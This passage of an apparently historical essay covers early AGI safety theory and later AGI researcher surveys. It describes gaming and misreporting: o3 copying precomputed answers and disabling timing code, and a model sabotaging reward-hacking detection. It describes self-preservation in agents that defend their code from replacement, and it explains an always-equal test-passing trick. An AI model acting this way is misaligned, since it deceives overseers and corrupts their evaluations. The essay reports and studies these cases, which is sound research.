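This result depends on how Ring and Orseau defined a goal. Their goal-seeking agent's utility depends only on what it observes, so it is like a version of Omohundro's chess robot whose only goal is a high number on its win counter. Their argument does not apply to an agent whose goal is about the world itself, but they didn't say how to build one.

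They thought the knowledge-seeking agent might be the most suitable for an AGI because it was the only one that behaved as designed. It would not necessarily be safe, since its only goal would be to learn, and harm to a person would give it no reason to stop an experiment.

### Why a deluded agent would defend itself

Ring and Orseau argued that a machine that fed itself a false reward could be dangerous, even if it did nothing useful. The reinforcement learner has to falsify only one number, its reward, so it can still observe everything else and plan as well as before. They compared it to a drug user who can still reason.

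Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps ahead of it and the box gives it a reward of 1 for each. If somebody replaces its code after 100 steps, it loses the remaining 900. It cannot get more than 1 a step, so the only way to do better is to prevent the replacement. They compared it with a "survival agent", whose utility is 1 while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In a simplified case, both agents had the same best policy. This is the drive for self-protection that Omohundro described, in an agent that has nothing else left to achieve.

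In the simplified case, the environment can replace the agent only with a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and sets the reward to zero. The result also covers only agents that already know their environment. Ring and Orseau thought it reasonable to expect learning agents to end up behaving similarly. They called their results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems, though they gave proofs where they could.

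The other agents are harder to predict. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can deceive themselves only by replacing their whole view of the world, which leaves them unable to see danger coming. The goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Even the survival agent can behave badly by its own standard. It may never repeat an action that once led to the temporary deletion of its code, and so never find out that the danger has passed.

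Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, as LessWrong's entry *Delusion Box* notes. Ring and Orseau added the comparison between kinds of agent and the link to survival. Theorists are still working out what death means for such an agent. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to utility functions other than reward. Some of the programs AIXI considers eventually stop producing observations, and one interpretation is that the agent should treat the probability of this as its chance of dying.

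### Dewey's value learner

In *Learning What to Value*, a paper at the same conference, Daniel Dewey (2011) argued that rewarding an ideal reinforcement learner for helping people never makes it care about helping them, as designers hope it will, because its goal is always to maximise expected reward. Suppose a nurse presses a button to reward a care robot whenever it has fed a patient. The robot learns that feeding patients leads to button presses, but its goal doesn't change. If it later finds that it can press the button itself, it has no further reason to feed anyone.

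Dewey proposed a "value learner", which does not know its own utility function at first and treats experience as evidence about it. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(h | past, a) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)]

where the outer sum runs over possible future histories h and the inner sum over possible utility functions U. The agent considers how likely each future is if it takes the action. It scores that future by every utility function that might be the right one, and weights each score by how probable that utility function would be, given everything the agent had observed by then.

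Suppose an assistant assigns a 60% probability to its owner wanting tea and 40% to her wanting coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the assistant makes tea without asking, the expected value is 0.6. Asking first interrupts her, which subtracts 0.1, but the assistant can then always make the right drink, so the expected value is 0.9. The value learner therefore asks, even without a rule telling it to. Stuart Russell later built his principles for safe AI on a similar uncertainty about what people want.

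The agent still needs what Dewey called "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about the right utility function, and supplying that idea is most of the difficulty. Suppose the coffee machine works only half the time. A neutral question now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.7. A leading question that always gets the answer "tea" has an expected utility of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, if the assistant counts that answer as good evidence. Such an assistant will therefore talk its owner into wanting whatever is easiest to provide. A better rule would give no weight to answers that the assistant had steered, but it would require a definition of steering.

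In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when agents that learn their values have this problem, and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning* keeps the reward but treats it as evidence about the utility function, and constrains the agent's actions to remove the incentive to tamper with the reward. Such tampering is usually called "wireheading", after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. *Risks of general artificial intelligence* summarises a paper by Potapov and Rodionov, who wanted a version of AIXI to learn values from more "mature" systems instead of from rewards. Their approach requires a mature system with good values.

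### Hibbard's agent that judges by its model

Hibbard's answer to the delusion box was to change what the utility function measures. In Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a paper for AGI-12, the agent learns a model of the environment and calculates utility from the state of the world in that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) × u₀(h, z)

Here z is one possible account of what has happened in the world, and P(z | h) is its probability given the agent's history. Suppose the agent's job is to keep a room warm. An agent that judges its success by the thermometer can succeed by holding a match under it. If Hibbard's agent did this, it would remember lighting the match, so its model would not count the reading as evidence that the room is warm. It turns on the heater if it estimates that doing so raises the chance of a warm room from 30% to 90%.

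Hibbard pointed out that this does not contradict Ring and Orseau, because their self-deluding agents calculate utility from observations alone, while his agents also take their own actions into account. He had shown with examples that agents like his can avoid self-delusion, but not that they always will. His argument that such an agent keeps observing the world applies only if the world is partly random. An agent that has learned a fully predictable world can work out what is happening without observing it.

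The agent also needs an accurate model. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair answer about large errors, but a search for the highest score can also exploit small ones.

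### Two stages and a sum over people

An agent's model of the world does not determine its goals. Hibbard wanted the agent to learn human values statistically. Translation programs had learned languages better this way, from large samples, than from linguists' rules. But learning values seemed to require a powerful AI, which would be dangerous until it had learned them, so he divided the work between two agents.

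One agent only observes and reports. It looks for the single program that best explains its history, weighing how well a program fits against how long it is. Hibbard proved that this search is finite. A program that lists every observation in the history fits perfectly. If it is n bits long, it scores 4⁻ⁿ, and any longer program scores less even if it also fits perfectly, so the agent has to check only programs of up to n bits. The search is still infeasible in practice, since there are more than 10³⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits.

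Hibbard also proved that the observing agent reports its model accurately and does nothing else. Its history is complete before it reports, and it makes no predictions about what the report will cause, so it has no reason to manipulate anyone. But for that history to show how people respond to actions, something else has to act. Hibbard proposed using "many safe, human-level surrogate AI agents", but anyone who could build those would already have solved a large part of the problem.

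The other agent acts in the world and takes its values from the observer's model. For each possible future, it shows the modelled version of each person a short interactive tour of that future and asks for a rating between 0 and 1. It then applies to each rating a concave function, which rises steeply at first and then flattens, and averages the results. An improvement therefore counts for more if the person was badly off.

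The square root is such a function. Suppose two people rate two options:

| Option | Ratings | Plain sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 and 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.00 + 0.32 = 1.32 |
| B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 |

A plain sum favours A, although A leaves one person with almost nothing. The sum of square roots favours B. Even if the function must be concave, the designers still have to decide how much equality matters, because different concave functions can favour different outcomes. If they raise each rating to the power 0.9, which is also concave, A scores 1.13 and B scores 1.07, so the agent chooses A.

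Two further rules prevent simple forms of manipulation. The agent uses people's values as they were when it started, so it gains nothing by changing people until they like whatever it does. It also counts only the people who were alive then, so it has no reason to create many people who are easy to please. With the values fixed, the agent would eventually be serving people who no longer existed. Hibbard therefore thought it should update the values periodically, but he warned that such updates would not be covered by the proofs that an agent will not change its own utility function.

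Hibbard acknowledged that he could not prove the acting agent avoids all unintended behaviour. He noted that the modelled people only look at a future and do not live in it. This is a serious weakness, because the agent would search an enormous number of futures for the ones with the best ratings. It could find a world that looks wonderful on brief inspection but is miserable to live in, and so deceive the modelled people much as Ring and Orseau's agents deceive themselves.

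His companion paper at the same conference, on decision support, offered a way to look for such mistakes. Hibbard wanted to run a proposed AI inside a simulation before anyone built it, so that its designers could use a display something like Google Earth to explore the future it would create. He worried that the simulated AI might try to bribe the designers to change the simulation in its favour, so he gave it no utility for anything after the simulation ended and let nobody view the results until then.

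### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Muehlhauser and Hibbard discussed how much a design like this could achieve. Hibbard thought that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation". He said that getting the first superintelligence to learn human values and act on them would be like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

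Hibbard then argued that the designers did not have to get everything right. He reasoned that every reasonable person gives human extinction the lowest possible value, so many ways of combining people's values would also rate it very low. An AI that followed such a combination would not take people apart for their atoms.

Muehlhauser objected that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that some people, such as the philosopher David Benatar, think it would be better if humans did not exist. He also objected that designers would still have to define "human", which means deciding whether infants, people with brain injuries and digital copies of people count. Hibbard changed "lowest" to "nearly lowest" and withdrew his claim that the range of adequate methods was broad, but he kept the rest of his argument.

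Hibbard's averaging formula answers the objection about Benatar. If 1% of people rated extinction at 1 and everyone else rated it at 0, extinction would average 0.01, and almost any other future would score higher. The formula does not solve the problem of definitions, because a machine with the wrong definition of a human could preserve something else and still score very well.

Hibbard was more worried about a machine that knew exactly what its rich and powerful owners wanted and dominated everyone else on their behalf. His own mathematics could easily allow this, because the acting agent works from a list of people that its designers compile, and the equations are the same whether the list has ten names or seven billion. Muehlhauser shared this fear, but he was just as worried about well-meaning designers who did not take unintended consequences seriously.

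### GOLEM and goals that last

Even a machine with the right goals might lose them while rewriting itself. In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) proposed a design that he hoped would keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence. GOLEM is a layer around an ordinary AGI system. One component searches for better versions of the system's program, and another predicts what each version would bring about. A fixed evaluator scores the predicted results against the original goals, and the highest-scoring version takes over. Goertzel wanted the system to either keep pursuing those goals or stop acting altogether.

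He called his argument for this "informal but careful". The predictions require much of the computation that he had called impractical in 2010. If the search considers a million programs and the predictor simulates a thousand futures for each, a single upgrade takes a billion simulations. The predictor also has to be right about programs more intelligent than any it has seen.

Keeping a goal stable also does not make it a good one. Ring and Orseau remarked that Schmidhuber's self-rewriting Gödel machine would still use the delusion box. The machine would perfectly preserve its goal of obtaining reward.

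Goertzel later lost confidence in unchangeable components. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024), he wrote that an adaptable system will often find ways around its fixed parts, or ask, bribe or persuade someone to change them. Instead, he wanted the system to have a "metagoal" of managing its own goals sensibly, so that they stay the same or change only slowly.

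The simplest version uses a theorem about contractions, which are processes that bring any two starting points closer together. Suppose each revision changes a system's goals by at most half as much as the revision before. If the first revision moves them by 1 unit, the total movement cannot exceed 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units, however often the system revises itself. Without this shrinking, for example if every revision moved the goals by 1 unit, there would be no limit on how far they could move. Nobody has shown that a real AGI's revisions would shrink like this. Goertzel only sketched his proofs, and he did not expect a full solution that was both general and realistic.

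### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

AI systems now do much of what the delusion-box analysis describes. In "reward hacking", a system gets a high score by exploiting how its developers measure success, without doing the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, studied this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a faster program. It found the correct answer already computed by the scoring software, returned it as its own, and disabled the code that made the timing accurate. METR asked it ten times whether this was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time.

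o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, or about 30%, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks, or 0.7%. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. This fits Ring and Orseau's calculation, in which an agent cheats once it is confident enough that cheating will work.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when a model learns to cheat during training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those methods worked. In one method, which is almost exactly a delusion box in software, the model returns an object that registers as equal to anything the test compares it with, so it passes whatever the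 right answer is. The model learned to cheat and then began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The problem has continued. Clark (2026) covered mathematical agents at Google DeepMind that cheated in the newsletter issue *Import AI 472*.

This behaviour probably has a different explanation from Ring and Orseau's. Their agent seeks reward and calculates that the box will supply it. o3 had finished training when METR tested it, so a high score brought it no reward. More likely, training had strengthened habits that used to earn high scores. Alex Turner had argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training with rewards need not produce a system that seeks reward. Dewey's care robot never changes its goal, but training can change a neural network's, for better or worse.

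MacDiarmid and colleagues found further evidence for this explanation. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated as much as before, but most of its other misbehaviour disappeared. The instruction did not change how much reward cheating earned, so an agent that pursued only reward would have had no reason to behave differently elsewhere. Neither study tested Ring and Orseau's more worrying prediction, that an agent that cheated successfully would protect its own code to keep receiving reward.

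## What did the AGI research community as a whole think of the risks?

Wang also told Muehlhauser in April 2012 that the AGI community had ignored Yudkowsky's Friendly AI approach. No survey of the period included a question about Friendly AI by name, but between 2009 and 2012 several people asked AGI researchers whether they expected human-level machines to turn out well or badly. Most respondents expected AGI to do more good than harm, though many of them also thought it could end in catastrophe.

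### Surveys at the conferences of 2009 and 2011

About 100 people attended AGI-09, the second AGI conference, in Arlington, Virginia, according to *Roadmap for Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2009). Goertzel, his father Ted and Seth Baum questioned 21 of them. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported that 11 of the 21 were at universities, including six doctoral students, and that all but four of the 21 were actively doing AI research.

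Respondents estimated the probability of a bad outcome for humanity from the first AGI to pass the Turing test, meaning that it could converse well enough to pass for a human. They gave separate estimates for an AGI built by an open-source project, the US military, and a for-profit company, and their answers varied widely. Four people put the probability above 60% in all three cases. Seventeen of the 21 thought the risk depended on the builder, but they disagreed about which was the most dangerous. Some worried mainly about the machine itself, and others about the people who would control it.

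The Singularity Institute argued that the danger came from the machine itself. Someone who accepted that argument could still have given different risk estimates for different builders, because some would be more careful than others, but those answers fit a worry about misuse at least as well.

The sample was only 21 people, and they may have had reasons to sound hopeful, since they answered under their own names and one of the people asking was an organiser of the conference. *AGI-09 Survey*, by forecasting researchers at AI Impacts, says that people at such a conference were probably highly selected for optimism about how soon human-level AI would arrive. They were probably also selected for optimism about its effects, since anyone sure that AGI would kill everybody had a good reason not to work on it.

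Goertzel and the writer James Barrat ran a simpler survey by email after the AGI-11 conference in August 2011. Mills's *AGI-11 survey* reports that 60 of the more than 200 registrants replied, and about 85% of them marked as true the statement that AGI would be "a net positive event for humankind". The only other option was "false", and many respondents complained about the lack of choices. Someone who saw a 1% chance of extinction and someone who saw a 40% chance could both have answered "true".

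The low response rate also leaves a lot of room for error. Fifty-one people answered "true". If 200 people had registered, the real share who agreed could have been anywhere from 26%, if everyone who didn't respond disagreed, to 96%, if they all agreed.

### Very good or very bad

On 16 January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute polled the audience at its Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2011) reports 35 responses, from about 41% of those present. Only eight respondents worked mainly in AI and robotics. Another eight were in computer science and engineering, six were philosophers, and the rest came from other academic fields or business. The poll is therefore weak evidence about AGI researchers, although it found no significant differences between fields in how good or bad respondents expected the outcome to be.

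Participants gave a probability for each of five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and put more weight on the two extremes than on the middle. Many individuals gave high probabilities to both extremes, so the result was not simply a split between optimists and pessimists. Expecting either extreme is reasonable with a very powerful technology, since a machine that could cure most diseases could probably also do enormous damage, and one too weak to do either would not make much difference.

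Sandberg and Bostrom recommended treating the results with great caution, because the group was small and self-selected. Sandberg added in a blog post, *When will we get our robot overlords?* (Anders3 2011), that people who answer such surveys seem to share a fairly similar mental model. Agreement between the surveys is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

At least one AGI researcher at the Oxford conference publicly sided with the Singularity Institute. Moshe Looks, who worked at Google and had written several AGI papers with Goertzel, told AI developers that "you really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says", however annoying it was to admit that he was right. Tallinn, one of the institute's donors, recounted the remark in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. He also said that the AI developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of the problem.

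### The AGI-12 group and everyone else

The best survey of the period is by Müller and Bostrom, because it put the same questions to AGI researchers and to other experts. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about "high-level machine intelligence", by which they meant a machine able to practise most human professions no worse than an ordinary person does. They asked respondents to assume that such a machine would exist one day and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. They approached four groups between November 2012 and May 2013:

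- people who had attended AGI-12 or the meeting on AGI's impacts that accompanied it;
- people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised;
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence;
- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

The figures for the outcomes are average probabilities, in per cent:

| Group | Replies | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Existential catastrophe |
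|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-12 | 72 of 111 | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Philosophy and theory | 43 of 88 | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |

The AGI-12 group, the people most committed to building general intelligence, were also the most worried about it on average. They gave existential catastrophe three times the probability that the most-cited authors did. They also expected a faster transition. Their median probability that machines would greatly surpass humans was 15% within two years of matching them and 90% within thirty years, compared with 5% and 50% for the most-cited authors.

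The average doesn't show how much the 72 disagreed. It would also have been 24% if 17 of them had been certain of catastrophe and the other 55 had ruled it out.

The AGI-12 group was also not a typical sample of AGI researchers. They had attended a conference at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, with two days on the dangers of AGI attached, and received the questionnaire about ten days later. Some probably came because they were already worried, and others may have become worried there. Asked about promising research approaches, 46% of the group chose whole brain emulation, a speciality of the institute, while none of the most-cited authors did.

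This affects the survey's best-known result, that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Of the 170 responses, 115 came from participants in the two conferences that Müller or the Oxford institute had organised or hosted. The other 55 respondents put the chance at about 20% on average.

The remaining groups also had selection problems, since nine in ten of the Greek researchers and seven in ten of the most-cited authors did not answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused, writing that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These did not suggest that sceptics had stayed away, but they were too few to be sure. Some sceptics did reply. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton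 attributed the fear of AI largely to sales of books and films.

### Kruel's interviews

Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, asked a question much closer to the Scary Idea. In one version, he asked for the probability that "badly done" AI would cause human extinction, and he defined such AI as an AGI that can modify itself and is not provably non-dangerous. From 2011 he emailed researchers to find out how academics saw the risks from AI, and he published their answers under their names. He interviewed 37 experts, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the email and the questions.

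Most of them found extinction implausible. Four of the people whose answers AI Impacts quotes had presented papers at AGI conferences:

- Brandon Rohrer put the probability below 1%.
- Paul Cohen said it was near zero from where he sat.
- J. Storrs Hall called it unlikely but not inconceivable, and imagined it happening only if a military had built the AI into a doomsday device.
- Wang thought it made little sense to talk about probability here.

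At the other extreme, the computer scientist Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the 24% from AGI-12, but the two groups differed in several ways. AI Impacts sorted 27 of Kruel's interviewees by field and counted only ten AGI researchers. Kruel's interviewees also answered a stranger by email, in public, where a high number might have embarrassed them, while the AGI-12 group answered anonymously after a conference about risk. Either setting could have shifted the answers. Also, nobody asked the AGI-12 group Kruel's question.

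### Expecting benefit and fearing catastrophe

The 85% at AGI-11, which Goertzel could cite as evidence that his colleagues were optimistic, is compatible with the 24% at AGI-12, which the institute could cite as evidence that they were frightened. The AGI-12 group's average probabilities add up to 53% for a good outcome and 36% for a bad one. Someone who held those views, and took "net positive" to mean "more likely good than bad", would have answered "true" at AGI-11 while believing that AGI had nearly a one in four chance of destroying humanity.

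The answer might change if the respondent also considered how good or bad each outcome would be. Suppose an extremely good outcome is worth 10, a good one 3, a bad one −3 and a catastrophe −10. The AGI-12 averages then give an expected value of 2.8 + 0.75 − 0.36 − 2.4 = +0.79, so AGI would be worth having. If a catastrophe counts as −20, because it also rules out all later generations, the result is −1.61. A true-or-false answer doesn't show how bad the respondent thinks a catastrophe would be.

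The 24% also doesn't show whether the group accepted the Scary Idea, because the question covered every way AGI might arrive and the Scary Idea was only about AGI built without a proof of safety. A respondent might think that an AGI without such a proof has a 90% chance of killing everyone, that one with a proof has no chance of doing so, and that there is a 73% chance somebody finds the proof in time. Her overall probability of catastrophe would be 0.27 × 0.9, or about 24%. Another respondent could give the same figure because she thinks the risk is 24% with or without a proof.

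The surveys show that AGI researchers did not generally consider the danger negligible. Even the Greek association's figure of 6% is twice the 3% risk at which the airline passenger in Müller's example would have got off the plane.

### How the forecasts have done

Most of the surveys also asked in which year the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. These are the median answers:

| Survey | Milestone | 10% | 50% | 90% |
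|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 | Passing the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford, January 2011 | Replacing humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel's interviews | Matching humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| AGI-12 group | Doing most human professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Most-cited authors | Doing most human professions | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

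At AGI-11, nearly half expected AGI before 2030 and nearly 90% before 2100, with each respondent free to define AGI.

The Turing test forecast now looks too late. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a human character, and much less often when it was not. One AGI-09 respondent had predicted that a machine would need to fake human idiosyncrasies to pass. The comparison slightly favors the machine, because the surveyors had told respondents who asked about the test to imagine an hour's conversation.

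Kruel's 50% date of 2035 looks late too. His definition allowed a machine to be better at some things than others, and by late 2026 AI systems were proving long-open mathematical conjectures and doing much of the programming at the companies that make them. The professions milestone is harder because it covers most professions, including cooking, nursing and electrical work. It has not been reached, but that does not count against the AGI-12 group's forecast, since a straight line from a 10% chance by 2022 to a 50% chance by 2040 gives only about 19% by 2026.

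Mainstream academics were more sceptical about AGI. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one per cent said it would take more than fifty years, and another 41% said never.

The AGI researchers were less successful at predicting how progress would happen. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) found that most of those surveyed at AGI-09 favoured designs that combine several approaches, and doubted that $100 billion a year would speed up progress much. Several feared that so much money would encourage administration and corruption, and many thought progress depended on breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. In the 2020s companies spent more than $100 billion a year, mostly on computing for a single approach, neural networks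 trained on enormous amounts of data. The respondents were therefore estimating the risks of machines rather different from those that were later built.

### The two conferences in Oxford

The AGI community and people worried about AGI had their largest meeting in December 2012. The Future of Humanity Institute hosted AGI-12 in Oxford from 8 December, and on 10 and 11 December it held AGI-Impacts, the first conference on the impacts and risks of AGI, at St Anne's College. In his editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller thanked the AGI community for its openness to questions of security and wrote that its members had initiated the link between the two events. By his account, about 150 people took part in AGI-12, and the vast majority also attended AGI-Impacts. In a paper with Bostrom, he reported 111 participants, only seven of whom came just for AGI-Impacts.

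In the call for papers, the organisers asked, among other things, which directions of research people should "de-emphasize" or avoid, an unusual question at an event attached to a conference of people building AGI. They received 39 submissions and accepted 11 after double-blind review. Omohundro gave one keynote. The security expert Bruce Schneier gave the other, and argued that security depends on keeping up trust, which many parties undermine, including agents of the state. Shulman asked in his talk whether people could use untrustworthy emulations of human brains to make trustworthy ones. Bostrom also spoke at AGI-12, so the researchers heard him even if they skipped the second conference.

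The Singularity Institute's $1,000 prize for work on safe AGI was open to papers from both events. The institute named it the Turing Prize in the centenary year of Alan Turing's birth, and its newsletter quoted his prediction that machines would at some stage take control. Hibbard, who won the prize, regularly attended the AGI conferences, but he told Hobson (2012), in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, "I'm not trying to create AI." He expected IBM, Google, the US defence research agency DARPA or some other large organisation to do that. He compared his work to research on climate change, another unintended consequence of things people want, such as warm houses.

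In 2014 the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* published nine of the papers and talks in a special issue edited by Müller. He dropped the word "impacts" from its title because the submissions were mostly about risks. The issue included Goertzel's GOLEM design, Brundage's critique of machine ethics, Kornai's argument from Gewirth and Sandberg's paper on emulations. Omohundro proposed building up safe AI in stages, with mathematical proofs about the systems at each stage. Yampolskiy examined how to stop a machine from satisfying its utility function through a useless shortcut.

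Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh tested five famous predictions about AI and judged them poor, especially the optimistic ones. One of the five was Omohundro's, although his paper came first in the issue. Including both critics and supporters of the same argument is a good sign about the standards of the work. But only two of the nine papers, Goertzel's and one by Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov, were by people running AGI projects.

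### Academic respectability

Müller noted in the editorial that none of the nine papers called the future development of AI a "singularity", and that only one of the 39 submissions had the word in its title or subtitle. He concluded that the word was "now pretty much discredited in academic circles", except for a 2010 article by Chalmers and the debate that followed. He associated it with Kurzweil, transhumanism and a faith in technology that ignored the difficulties and risks of AI, and he thought it was becoming the trademark of an ideology. He also pointed out that the Singularity Institute had changed its name, though the institute had given brand confusion as the reason.

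Müller's evidence only weakly supports his conclusion. His call for papers mentioned superintelligent machines and AGI but not a singularity, and people who submit papers tend to adopt the organisers' vocabulary. An academic publisher had also published a volume on "singularity hypotheses" in 2012, though Müller complained of vitriolic exchanges in its comments. But he was right that the word "singularity" put people off. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* recounts that its author had followed the Singularity Institute since 2006 and took its ideas seriously, but was embarrassed to mention it because the first word of its name set off "insanity alarms" in listeners.

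Müller was nearly as critical of his own side. He feared that work on AGI risk might resemble theology, partly because people knew so little about AGI. He added that they might be unable to understand an AGI far more intelligent than themselves, even with much better information. Yudkowsky had warned against making claims about all possible minds, and Müller thought the warning applied even more strongly to claims about all possible intelligent systems. He still considered cautious progress better than none.

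### Had the community ignored Friendly AI?

The conference proceedings give a rough measure of how much AGI researchers wrote about safety. *AGI 2008*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, lists 49 papers from the first AGI conference. Judging by the titles, and counting generously, seven concern ethics, safety or the consequences of AGI. Six of these were among the eight papers of a separate workshop. They include Omohundro's paper on drives and one by Hugo de Garis, who was building an artificial brain in China and foresaw a bitter conflict over whether humanity should build godlike machines. The seventh, Ronald Arkin's paper on ethical control of lethal robots, was the only one among the 41 papers outside the workshop.

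None of the 46 papers in *Proceedings of the 2nd Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (2009) has a title about safety or ethics, although the editors, Goertzel, Hitzler and Hutter (2009), mention a post-conference workshop on the future of AI. Among the 41 papers in *Proceedings of the 3d Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (2010), the only one with such a title is Waser's paper on a safe motivational system. Excluding the 2008 workshop, that makes two of 128 papers in three years.

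The subject became more prominent in 2011. Yudkowsky, Dewey, Waser, and Ring and Orseau all presented papers on it at AGI-11, and Dewey and Hibbard did so at AGI-12. Some of these authors were insiders. Orseau had presented a paper on data compression at AGI-10, and Hibbard had written on prediction and on measuring intelligence for the first two conferences.

Muehlhauser and Wang had their exchange eight months before the Oxford meetings. Wang's remark fairly described what most AGI researchers had published by then. He claimed only that they had ignored one approach to the danger, not the danger itself, and the surveys are consistent with that. The remark was less fair to Goertzel, who had criticised the approach at length in 2010, and to Waser, who had proposed an alternative. Most of the AGI-12 participants who stayed for AGI-Impacts were at least willing to listen. The two AGI projects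 that contributed to the special issue each offered their own safety proposal.

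## What did outside critics find wrong with the Singularity Institute?

The Singularity Institute's most thorough critics came from outside AGI development. In May 2012, after repeated questions from readers about donating to the institute, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not recommend it. He found the institute's arguments for its work wrong and poorly made. He thought the work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it had would make a catastrophe more likely.

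Dario Amodei, a biophysicist, commented on a draft. According to MIRI (2014), Amodei, Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser on 27 October 2013 to discuss strategy. All three critics later worked on AI safety. Amodei co-founded Anthropic and runs it, Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley, and Karnofsky led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic.

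### A theory nobody could test

Karnofsky began by supposing that the institute builds a superintelligence, writes a formal argument that its goals are good, and has 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%. He quoted the decision theorist Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers have proved systems secure and later found that the proofs were wrong or used the wrong definition of "secure". Karnofsky added that the programmers might state their values exactly and only then discover that those values lead to catastrophe. The machine might also have a flawed picture of the world that causes no trouble until it has changed a great deal.

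He gave no calculation, but small risks add up quickly. If a design has ten places where a mistake would be fatal, and the experts have an 80% chance of getting each one right, the whole design has only about an 11% chance of being right.

Yudkowsky replied that human values are complicated but finite. He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many careful people would miss something, which was a fair question, since Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure. Yudkowsky said he would be pretty relaxed about the outcome given two hundred years and no penalty for wrong guesses. But Karnofsky was worried because, by the institute's own account, a single wrong guess could be fatal. He thought that complex plans usually fail "when unaccompanied by feedback loops".

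He also doubted that the theory would ever be needed. He thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He argued that specialised AI might transform the world first, or give people much better ways to study AGI. He also argued that programmers often cannot separate intelligence from helpfulness. For example, the makers of Apple's assistant Siri could judge its intelligence only by whether it helped people. Developers later trained chatbots in a similar way, by having people rate their answers. But METR's tests of o3 show that a very capable system can still knowingly do something its user does not want.

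### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of program, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes better than most people but only displays them, so the driver decides what to do. He contrasted tools with agents, which carry out their own plans.

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, and the emails that followed it, had already discussed an AGI of this type. Karnofsky sketched it as a short program:

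1. Work out what the user wants.
2. For each possible action, predict the result from a fixed set of data.
3. Score each predicted result by what the user wants.
4. Report the best action, with a display that lets the user explore its consequences.

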